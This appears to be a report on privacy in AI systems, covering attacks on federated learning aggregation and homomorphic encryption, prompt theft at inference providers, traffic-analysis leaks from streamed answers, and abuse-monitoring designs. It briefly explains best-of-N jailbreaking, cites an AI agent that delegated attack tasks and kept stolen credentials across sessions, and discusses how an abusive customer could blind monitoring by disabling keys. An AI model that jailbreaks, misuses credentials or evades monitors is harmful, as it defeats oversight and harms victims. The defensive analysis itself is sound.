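Pasquini and colleagues say that secure aggregation, as combined with federated learning at the time, gave participants no extra protection against a malicious server. That is fair for protocols that don't check the model, but masks tied to the model stop this attack. Such masks can't be used in systems that deliberately combine updates from different versions of a model, a case Pasquini and colleagues leave open. An aggregator can also send everyone the same doctored model. It might then extract pictures from the summed updates,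 although it would not know whose they were.

### Comparing one round with the next

Even correct sums from real participants can reveal one participant's update if the membership changes between rounds. If participant 3 misses the second round and the others send the same updates as before, subtracting the second sum from the first gives participant 3's update.

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Sum |
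|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 8 | Absent | 13 |

The aggregator subtracts 13 from 15 and learns that participant 3's update was 2. Fresh masks don't prevent this, because the aggregator compares the sums after removing the masks.

In ordinary training, the model changes after each round, and so do the updates. If participants 1 and 2 sent 4 and 7 in the second round, the difference would be 4, which is not participant 3's update. A malicious aggregator can avoid this problem by sending out the old model again.

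Pasquini and colleagues describe an attack by Lam and others (2021) that compares many rounds with larger changes in membership. Each sum gives the aggregator an equation in the participants' updates, and with enough equations it can solve for them. The attack requires the same model and the same local data in every round, and some information about who took part in each. It doesn't work on phones that train only once. Hospitals are better targets because they return for every round and may use all their records each time. Training on a new random sample of records in each round makes the comparison less accurate.

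### When a decrypted result reveals the key

Homomorphic encryption can also hide the total from the aggregator, but the decrypted total may reveal the secret key. Li and Micciancio showed this in 2021 for CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic. Their attack is passive, so it works even if everyone follows the protocol.

In the earlier single-number example, the encrypted total was (9,358, 5,859), the scale 100 and the modulus 10,000. The decrypted result was 3.71 instead of the true 3.7 because it included the encryption noise. An aggregator that learns this result from a colluding participant can multiply it by the scale and write

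9,358 + 5,859*s* = 371 (mod 10,000).

The only solution is the secret key, *s* = 7. The noise normally prevents anyone from writing such an equation exactly, but here the result contains the noise. A real key has thousands of unknown coefficients, but a ciphertext supplies thousands of equations to solve for them. With the key, the aggregator can decrypt every individual update it has stored.

Exact schemes such as BFV round the noise away before returning a result, so cryptographers generally thought them immune. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues (2024), in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, showed that decryption errors can still reveal the noise. In a simple scheme that encrypts single bits, again with a modulus of 10,000, an encryption of 0 decrypts correctly as long as its noise stays below a quarter of the modulus, or 2,500. The attacker adds the ciphertext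 to itself repeatedly, which multiplies the noise. If the sum of 833 copies still decrypts to 0 but the sum of 834 decrypts to 1, the original noise must have been 3, because 833 × 3 = 2,499 and 834 × 3 = 2,502.

The attacker still has to find out whether the noise was positive or negative, which it can do by combining ciphertexts. This gives it one equation for the key, and it repeats the process until it has enough equations to solve for the whole key.

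Checri and colleagues recovered a BFV key from Microsoft's SEAL library in 80 seconds on an ordinary laptop, using about 664,000 decryptions. Recovering keys from another library, OpenFHE, took up to 75 minutes. The attack failed against HElib because that library estimates the noise in each ciphertext and does not decrypt those with too much.

A federation that decrypts only the sum of its members' updates would not normally produce these results. To get them, the aggregator would have to submit its own combinations for decryption, and the key holders would have to answer hundreds of thousands of requests. The attack on CKKS is the more immediate danger for federated learning because it needs only an ordinary decrypted result.

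### Drowning the noise

When participants hold shares of a key, each normally sees both the encrypted total and the decrypted result, which is enough to carry out the CKKS attack. The usual defence is noise flooding, in which each key holder adds large, fresh noise to its decryption share.

Suppose the original noise is either 0 or 1, and a key holder adds a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. The total reveals the original noise only if it is 1 or 1,001, which happens one time in 1,000. Every other total is equally likely in both cases. Real systems need a far smaller chance of failure, so the flooding noise is usually about 2⁶⁴ times as large as the noise already in the ciphertext.

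Smaller amounts of flooding noise may only slow the attacker down. Checri and colleagues tested BFV in the Lattigo library with five key holders. With the library's default flooding noise, which was no larger than ordinary encryption noise, they recovered the key in about 18 minutes, compared with less than 7 for a single key without flooding. A slower version of the attack also worked with noise of typical size 2³⁰, a value suggested in the library's examples.

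The larger modulus that flooding requires can easily double the amount of data sent, according to Morona-Mínguez and colleagues. Checri and colleagues think that flooding reduces the precision of CKKS so much that the scheme becomes much less attractive when participants share the key. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues disagree, because their comparison found that CKKS can match or outperform BFV when both use large flooding noise.

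### Shares for different groups

Flooding may not be enough when any *t* of *n* key holders can decrypt. *On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Synchronized Decryptors* (Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, 2026) describes efficient key-recovery attacks on the main existing schemes in which the holders know beforehand who will decrypt.

In these schemes, each holder multiplies its share of the key by a factor that depends on which other holders take part. In the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, the secret is 42, the modulus is 101, and the three shares are 65, 88 and 10. Holders 1 and 2 recover the secret as 2 × 65 − 88 = 42. If holder 3 replaces holder 2, holder 1 has to use the factor 52 instead of 2, because 52 × 65 + 50 × 10 leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 101.

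Holder 1 may therefore answer twice for the same ciphertext, for instance if holder 2 goes offline before sending its share. The two answers contain the same secret share with different factors and flooding noise. Largillier, Paygambar and colleagues (2026) write in *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* that an attacker who collects answers for different groups can combine them to cancel the noise and recover the key shares. Colin de Verdière and colleagues prevent this by masking each answer with a pseudorandom function, so that answers for different groups can't be usefully combined.

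Holders can also answer without knowing who else will take part. The factors then multiply the flooding noise as well, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Asynchronous Lagrange-Based Threshold FHE with Smaller Modulus Overhead* that this can require a much larger modulus. Cho, Kim and Lee (2024) also recovered the key of an influential scheme based on Shamir's method, for certain combinations of *t* and *n*.

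MOSAIC-FL, a system that Largillier and colleagues tested on cancer genetics, replaces the collective key in every round. The participants choose new secrets, combine them into a new public key and share the secrets out again. Answers from different rounds belong to different keys, so an attacker can't combine them.

Largillier and colleagues measured the system with four participants, any three of whom could decrypt. The times are averages over 100 rounds.

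| Model | Round without encryption | Round with encryption | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting recognition, 428,000 parameters | 10.6 s | 17.3 s | 64% |
| Breast cancer classification, 679,000 parameters | 159.2 s | 167.1 s | 5% |

Encryption did not noticeably reduce either model's accuracy. With 16 participants and a threshold of nine, communication took 14.2 seconds per round, compared with less than 0.1 seconds without encryption. Largillier and colleagues call the overhead of replacing the key negligible but don't report it separately. All the participants ran on one machine, so hospitals connected over the internet would probably wait longer.

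The timings suggest that a small federation can practically generate a new key every round, but the security evidence is weaker. If a decryption fails partway through a round, a second attempt with a different group would still use the same key. Largillier and colleagues also assume that participants follow the protocol and don't collude, although collusion is a main reason for splitting a key. They say they use proper noise flooding but don't state how much noise they add.

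### What the correct result still reveals

Even perfect key custody doesn't hide training data from people entitled to the result. Participants receive the new model after each round, and the earlier attack on language models recovered other participants' sentences from the average gradient alone. A finished model may also reproduce training text it memorised.

Differential privacy limits this leakage by making the result partly random. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one person's data, and let M be the training procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

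Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so if a result that seems to expose Alice has a 10% chance without her data, it has at most a 16.5% chance, plus δ, with her data. An observer therefore can't conclude much about whether she took part.

The guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data. A guarantee for each phone usually covers everything its owner typed. For hospitals, a guarantee for each patient record is weaker than one for the whole hospital, and a patient with 20 records may get much less protection than the stated ε implies. Each training round also weakens the protection, so the guarantee has to cover the whole run.

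To obtain the guarantee, participants usually shrink any update larger than a limit *c*, which limits how much any one of them can affect the sum. Random noise with standard deviation σ*c* is then added. Flooding noise can't serve this purpose, because designers choose its scale to leave the useful digits of the result unchanged.

| Who can read the updates or the total | Who adds the noise | Main risk |
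|---|---|---|
| The operator reads the updates | The operator, to the total | It can leave the noise out |
| An enclave reads the updates | The attested program, to the total | A broken enclave exposes the updates |
| A separate key server decrypts the total | The key server, before releasing the total | It can keep the exact total |
| The aggregator or the participants read only the total | Each participant adds a small part | Other participants can leave out their parts |
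| The participant trusts nobody else | Each participant adds the full amount | The model becomes less accurate |

The last two rows differ in how much noise each participant adds. Suppose 100 participants want noise with a standard deviation of 1 in their total. In the method that Boenisch and colleagues examine, each of *M* participants adds noise with variance σ²*c*²/(*M* − 1). Here, each participant's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the total still has enough noise if one participant adds none. If each participant instead adds the full amount, the total has a standard deviation of 10 rather than the 1 they need.

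If each device adds only a little noise, the victim has little protection when the aggregator fills the round with fake devices that add none. The noise on the victim's update then has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A doctored model can also make the same image appear in the gradients of up to 70 neurons, and averaging these noisy copies removes much of the remaining noise.

Boenisch and colleagues tested their attack with 50 participants, each training on 20 pictures. When every participant except the victim was fake, the aggregator could separate most of the victim's pictures from one another. The detailed results give the share as 87%, but the text gives it as 95%. The separated pictures were still noisy. Real participants helped protect the victim even when the rest were fake. The share fell to 40% with ten real participants, including the victim, and to zero with 40.

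Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise to protect themselves. This seems sound advice for phone owners, who can't tell whether the other participants are real. Hospitals that have checked one another's identities can reasonably rely on each other's noise, as long as few members collude and the rest add slightly more noise to compensate.

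## What encrypted inference traffic still reveals

Most people send prompts to AI services without the protection of an enclave or homomorphic encryption. They rely on TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that secures ordinary websites. The server presents a certificate, the client and server agree on a session key, usually by Diffie-Hellman, and nobody between them can read or alter what they send. However, TLS doesn't control what the server does with the plaintext. It also doesn't hide the length of each message or stop an eavesdropper from storing the ciphertext until someone can break it.

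### Every hop decrypts the prompt

A TLS connection joins only two machines, and a prompt often crosses several connections. Suppose a developer's program uses the marketplace OpenRouter:

1. The program encrypts the prompt with a session key it shares with OpenRouter.
2. OpenRouter decrypts the prompt, picks a provider that runs the requested model, and encrypts the prompt again with a different session key.
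3. The provider's gateway decrypts it, checks the account and forwards it to a GPU server.
4. The server runs the model, and the answer travels back the same way.

Someone tapping any of these connections sees only ciphertext, but OpenRouter and the provider both handle the whole prompt and answer in plaintext. The developer's program checks only OpenRouter's certificate. It can't verify whether the provider runs the model itself or passes the prompt to another company.

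### Two million marked prompts

The industrial security company Dragos found a way to detect some of the copying en route. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and unique login credentials, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that three providers were breached, prompts were stolen and zero-retention settings were ignored.

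None of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped knew about the prompt theft until Dragos told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, an intruder took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of those requests before any model ran, so the intruder must have been copying traffic where it first arrived. Dragos thinks the intruder almost certainly took real customers' requests too.

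Some of the requests stolen at the other two providers had a zero-retention setting, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). That setting doesn't stop an intruder from copying a prompt while the provider processes it.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected what customers sent. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in from a Mac in France. Another routing service had forwarded some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred machines it couldn't identify and a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

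The systems of one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos didn't name, opened the links in more than half of the marked prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests that specified zero retention or no data collection. Prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models triggered the same program, so those prompts were reaching the lab too.

People sometimes opened the links too. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a copy of the prompt.

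The Chinese developer MiniMax offered an explanation for some automatic visits on 24 November. Its security monitor had extracted links from forwarded requests, stored them in its logs and opened some of them. Some of those requests were marked for zero retention, so by its own account MiniMax kept parts of prompts that senders had asked it not to keep. MiniMax disabled the monitor on the affected routes, deleted the stored links and reported no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. A security scanner could plausibly explain why a program opened a link, but not why six people's devices opened one weeks later. Dragos has not said which company's copy led to the Feishu message.

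Marked prompts can reveal copying only when someone uses the bait. A thief who reads a legal memo and ignores the AWS key leaves no trace, so there may have been more than three breaches. An opened link is weaker evidence of copying than a tested key, because a filter may check links without storing the rest of the prompt.

OpenRouter removed three providers on 22 November and took 125 endpoints (providers' access points for particular models) off its zero-retention list. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that the researchers had flagged some of these providers and that it removed further endpoints as a precaution. Dragos found no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter is now building similar tests and checking network paths for hidden forwarding. It links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together, but by 1 December it had not said which three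 providers it removed, so people who buy directly from a provider can't tell from the announcement whether theirs was one of them.

Encrypting each prompt to an attested enclave, after checking the attestation, would have stopped several of these leaks.

| What happened | Would encryption to an attested enclave have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder copied requests as they reached the provider | Yes, if only the enclave could decrypt them |
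| A routing service forwarded prompts to undisclosed sellers | Yes, the sellers would have received ciphertext |
| Sellers logged requests | Yes, unless the approved program wrote the log |
| A provider's scanner opened links | Only if the scanner ran outside the enclave |
| A provider's web crawler revisited a link for two months after one search request | No, if the search service received the link in plaintext |

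Attestation covers only the part of a job that stays inside the enclave, so it doesn't cover a search that has to go out to the web. An intruder who gets into the enclave's program, as one did at NEAR AI, can still read everything. Customers also lose some convenience, because a marketplace that can't read a prompt can't use the prompt's content to choose a model, or resend the prompt to a different enclave unless the customer's device encrypts it again.

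### Reading lengths through the encryption

Even if only the right machine can decrypt a prompt, anyone who carries the traffic can see when each message passes and how long it is. Chat services reveal a lot this way because they stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Modern TLS ciphers preserve length:

ciphertext length = plaintext length + C,

where C is a small constant.

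Suppose a model answers "You have diabetes." in four tokens of 3, 5, 9 and 1 characters, counting each space as part of the word after it. If the service sends each token in its own message with 60 bytes of fixed text, and TLS adds 22 bytes, an eavesdropper sees messages of 85, 87, 91 and 83 bytes. The eavesdropper can learn the fixed total of 82 bytes by using the same service, then subtract it to recover the token lengths. The third token of "You have migraines." would have 10 characters, so the eavesdropper can rule that answer out. "You have epilepsy." would produce the same pattern as diabetes, but a longer answer would have many more lengths to match.

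An enclave that streams its answers has the same problem, because encrypting the tokens with a different key doesn't change their lengths. A relay that hides the user's address from the AI service doesn't help either if the eavesdropper is on the user's own network.

In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct answers. Their attack used a language model trained to write plausible sentences with a given sequence of token lengths (McDonald and Bar Or, *Whisper Leak*, 2025). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, responded by adding a string of random length to every streamed token.

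McDonald and Bar Or at Microsoft tried to recognise the topic of a prompt instead of recovering the words. This approach also works when a service sends several tokens at a time. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted answers, and trained classifiers on message sizes and timing. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

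They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would have scored around 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

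An eavesdropper looking for a rare topic also has to avoid false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, the classifier would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of those 17 models it would find half.

These projections rest on a small test. For four models, precision dropped from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier had to find half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce exactly that drop. Scaled up to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target conversation, it becomes about 4.3 false alarms for every half a correct detection. Even if a test of that size produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 13 in 10,000. At that rate, a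 classifier that found a fifth of the target conversations would be right about once in 65 alerts. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the projections. However, their classifiers improved with more training data, and several alerts for the same person give an eavesdropper better evidence than one.

### Models, tasks and teams of agents

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether the traffic also reveals which model is running. They ran ten models on their own server and sent each model the same 60 prompts, 100 times each. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy from packet sizes, directions and timing. Even two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base were easy to tell apart, so an operator can't conceal which version it runs just by not disclosing it.

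When the model was known, the classifier could place a prompt in one of six categories, such as coding or summarising, with 76.7% accuracy. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Part of the classifier's accuracy comes from the size of the request, since people who want a summary usually paste in a document. The median summarising request was 1,388 bytes, while the medians for the other categories ranged from 78 to 283 bytes. Using only the encrypted traffic from the answers, the classifier was still right 67.4% of the time.

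Teams of AI agents leave longer traces in encrypted traffic because they call a model repeatedly. In one study, teams worked on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning, and a classifier identified the kind of task from their traffic with up to 90.7% accuracy. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

A real eavesdropper would probably do worse than the researchers did. They assumed that every conversation fits one of the listed categories and that the eavesdropper has labelled recordings from the same system. They tested models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters and captured the traffic close to its source, whereas a busy commercial service adds delays that vary with the load. Still, the results are strong enough that a law firm shouldn't assume its internet provider can tell only that the firm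 uses an AI service.

### What it costs to hide the pattern

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini. They tested padding on Microsoft's version of the service and the other two on OpenAI's.

| Defence | Classifier's score before | After | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly longer messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
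| Inserting dummy messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, but sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested.

Random padding hides a single token much better than a whole answer. If a service adds between 0 and 31 bytes to each token, with every amount equally likely, an eavesdropper can learn little from one message. Over 400 tokens, however, the total padding is usually within about 185 bytes of 6,200. Subtracting 6,200 from the total size and dividing by 400 therefore usually gives the average token length to within half a character. The eavesdropper can still count and time the messages.

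Random delays blur the timing of packets but leave their sizes visible. In a smaller test, Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier still identified the model 87.8% of the time from packet sizes alone. Adding random delays would therefore make little sense without padding.

After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding. The two researchers judged that this probably made the attack impractical with current techniques. But *NetEcho* (2025) examined seven ways in which mainstream services deliver answers, found the existing defences ineffective, and reconstructed both prompts and answers with an average success rate of 95%. That figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of words recovered exactly. The result suggests that random padding alone is too weak to protect a confidential conversation.

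A service could hide much more by sending messages of equal size at a constant rate, filling any gaps with dummy messages. This uses more bandwidth and may slow the answer. A simpler method is to wait for the whole answer and pad it to one of a few standard lengths. An eavesdropper would then learn only the answer's approximate length and how long it took. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait eight seconds for a 400-token answer instead of seeing the first words almost at once. Many doctors would probably accept that delay for a patient's notes, but few people would want it in casual conversation.

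### Recording now and decrypting later

An eavesdropper who can't decrypt a conversation today can store it. If someone later breaks the key exchange, the eavesdropper can work out the session key from the recorded messages and read everything that key protected. As with masked updates, the usual worry is a large quantum computer. Known quantum attacks on AES are far weaker than those on Diffie-Hellman and leave 256-bit keys with a comfortable margin of security.

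Suppose data must stay secret for x years, replacing the vulnerable encryption takes y years, and a practical attack arrives in z years. The data is at risk if

x + y > z.

If a psychiatric consultation should stay private for 40 years and the service needs one year to change its encryption, the old key exchange has to remain secure for 41 years. Model weights usually lose their value much sooner.

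Signatures don't carry this risk, because a forged signature can deceive only someone who checks it after the forgery. Breaking a server's signing key in 2035 would let an attacker impersonate the server from then on, but wouldn't reveal a conversation from 2026 that used a separate Diffie-Hellman exchange. Breaking a chip manufacturer's signature scheme would let attackers forge enclave attestations without physical access to a chip.

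### Larger RSA numbers

RSA, a public-key system from the 1970s, can both encrypt and sign. Its public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. The latest version of TLS uses RSA only for signatures. Older versions could also use it to encrypt the secret from which a session key is derived, so anyone who recorded such a session could decrypt it by factoring N. Some file-encryption systems still use RSA to protect keys in this way.

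Researchers measure progress in breaking RSA by factoring published challenge numbers, and an 829-bit number had held the record since 2020. In September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's coding agent, Devin, to factor an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source programs to GPUs and ran them on idle machines. Weis concluded that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys.

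The best published method for such numbers, the general number field sieve, takes time roughly proportional to

exp((64/9)^{1/3} (ln N)^{1/3} (ln ln N)^{2/3}).

By this estimate, 896 bits takes about 7 times as much work as 829 bits, and 1,024 bits takes 30 times as much as 896, so Weis's warning is credible. But 2,048 bits, the usual minimum today, takes about a billion times as much work as 1,024. Better code and idle GPUs won't make up that difference, though a better mathematical method might.

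### New weaknesses and the move to ML-KEM

Anthropic and OpenAI may have found such methods for some algorithms. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. They didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

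American officials had given conflicting assessments three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA warned of "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies' announcement doesn't specify whether elliptic curves are affected. This is the most important missing detail for anyone who sends prompts, because most TLS connections use a form of Diffie-Hellman based on these curves.

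The findings probably concern the older public-key methods, judging by the recommended remedy. Anthropic, OpenAI and the government all want organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, and ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) lists Google among the companies that support the call. The new standards are mainly meant to replace RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves, and would not fix a weakness in AES.

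For key exchange, the new standard is ML-KEM, published by the American standards agency NIST. It uses the same kind of noisy equation as CKKS. A toy version has the modulus 3,329, which is also the real one, and a public number *a* = 1,234:

1. Alice picks a small secret *s* = 2 and an error of 1, and publishes *b* = 1,234 × 2 + 1 = 2,469.
2. Bob wants to send the bit 1, which he represents by 1,665, about half the modulus. He picks a small secret *r* = 3 and the errors −1 and 1.
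3. Bob sends *u* = 1,234 × 3 − 1, which leaves 372, and *v* = 2,469 × 3 + 1 + 1,665, which leaves 2,415.
4. Alice computes *v* − *su* = 2,415 − 2 × 372 = 1,671. This is close to 1,665, so she reads the bit as 1. A result near 0 or 3,329 would have meant 0.

The real scheme uses several polynomials with 256 coefficients each. It sends 256 bits at once, and both sides derive a key from them. Recovering Alice's secret amounts to finding an unusually short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has published an efficient way to do this, even with a quantum computer.

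Browsers and servers usually combine ML-KEM with elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman and derive the session key from both secrets, so an attacker must break both. The commonly used middle-sized version of ML-KEM adds 1,184 bytes in one direction and 1,088 in the other, which is very little compared with most web pages. Finding and updating every old system takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadline forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems switching earlier. Updating a connection doesn't protect traffic that someone recorded before the update.

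### What a lattice attack would break

Anthropic and OpenAI said that their findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. This is reassuring for ML-KEM, but less so for homomorphic encryption schemes such as CKKS and BFV, which aren't among those standards. These schemes also rely on lattice problems, but they use much larger moduli. A larger modulus relative to the noise makes the problem easier to solve, so designers compensate with more coefficients. A new attack could conceivably weaken some CKKS settings while leaving ML-KEM secure.

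A general attack on lattices would also do more damage to homomorphic encryption than to TLS. A TLS key exchange that combines a lattice scheme with Diffie-Hellman would stay secure unless Diffie-Hellman had been broken too. A second layer of encryption can't protect a homomorphic ciphertext from the server, because the server has to compute on it. Sending the ciphertext over TLS would keep eavesdroppers out, but a server that had stored hospitals' encrypted updates could decrypt them all.

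Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, dated 8 December 2026, also prohibits anyone from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The safeguards cover attacks on post-quantum algorithms and apply even to customers Anthropic has approved for security work. The company expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but admits they may block legitimate work on new cryptography and number theory.

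This fits awkwardly with the joint announcement, in which the companies endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The restriction makes sense to give organisations time to replace vulnerable systems. The case is weaker for post-quantum algorithms, because organisations are about to depend on them for decades and outside researchers need to find any flaws first.

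## Detecting misuse and poisoned updates without reading them

Anthropic can enforce its ban on codebreaking only if some system reads what people ask Claude. This is the best argument for leaving keys with the operator, who needs to read prompts to detect abuse in them. Federated learning has the same problem, since an aggregator that can't read an update can't tell whether a participant falsified it. Opponents of operator-held keys reply that software can look for abuse without letting the operator's staff see the content. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such systems for business customers.

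### Why one prompt is not enough

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the rule that led to these systems. Since 9 June 2026, the company has required prompts and answers for its most capable models, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to be kept for 30 days. The rule overrode existing zero-retention arrangements.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record can't detect the series. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

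Keeping a longer record of requests also slows attackers down. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at 20 related requests, and an attacker wants to try 300 variations from one account without triggering it. If the monitor looks back 30 days, the attacker can send 19 requests every 30 days and needs almost 16 months. If it looks back 7 days, the attacker needs less than 4 months. An attacker with several accounts goes faster unless the monitor can link them.

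Many customers accepted this reasoning but still could not use the models. Storing data with Anthropic meant notifying their clients and rewriting contracts, and banks and law firms have rules about who may see certain records. Under the June rule, a small group of approved Anthropic reviewers could read flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers accepted the review itself but objected to Anthropic doing it.

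*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the retention rule, and that it could lose business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

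### Anthropic's answer

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. The public beta followed in November. With all its options switched on, the system works as follows:

1. The customer sends a prompt, and Claude processes it in plaintext and answers as usual.
2. The service moves a copy of the prompt and answer to the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted under the customer's key, and keeps none itself.
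3. Automated monitoring decrypts and reads a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for signs of stolen credentials and of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.
4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security staff collect the report, look up the conversations in their own storage and decide what to do.

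Anthropic runs the monitoring on its own platform. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs it, and the data stays in that provider's environment. Wells Fargo's security chief said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

This suits a bank that worries about a corrupt employee or a stolen password, because the bank wants to catch the culprit and its staff can read the evidence. But a company set up to carry out attacks would receive the warnings about itself, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* doesn't explain what happens in that case. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. If it also receives such results under the new system, it could suspend an abusive customer without reading any prompts.

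An abuser who holds the key might also disable it to try to prevent monitoring. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that within about an hour of a customer disabling a key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data on its systems which that key protects. Disabling the key to the monitoring records would presumably have a similar effect. Anthropic could respond by refusing further requests, as it already does when an organisation's retention settings don't meet the requirements for Fable 5. That would stop later abuse, but nobody outside the customer could investigate what had already happened.

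### OpenAI's answer

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it was then testing with early customers. Content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's key. In both cases, automated systems compare related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

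| | Anthropic's 30-day rule, on its own platform | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the key to stored content | Anthropic, or eligible customers who add their own key | The customer | The customer |
| What reads the stored plaintext | Automated systems, and approved reviewers after a flag | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud provider | OpenAI's automated systems |
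| Who sees an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full, OpenAI by category and severity |
| If the customer is the abuser | Anthropic can read the flagged conversations and act | The abuser receives the alert, and Anthropic's role is unclear | OpenAI can act on the category and severity alone |

OpenAI's design deals better with a dishonest customer, because the company learns that something is wrong and can restrict the account. But its staff can't check whether the alert is correct. Suppose that ten of a million sessions belong to attacks, and that the monitor catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. OpenAI would receive about 1,009 alerts, and only one in 112 would be correct. Someone who could read the sessions might dismiss most of the false alerts in minutes.

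A customer who wants to appeal can share the relevant content with OpenAI. An attacker would refuse, but so might a law firm whose flagged conversation contains a client's secrets, so OpenAI can infer little from a refusal. Severity ratings and repeated alerts would help distinguish the two. OpenAI could also suspend customers only in the clearest cases, but it would then have to let some real abuse continue.

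### What the customers still have to trust

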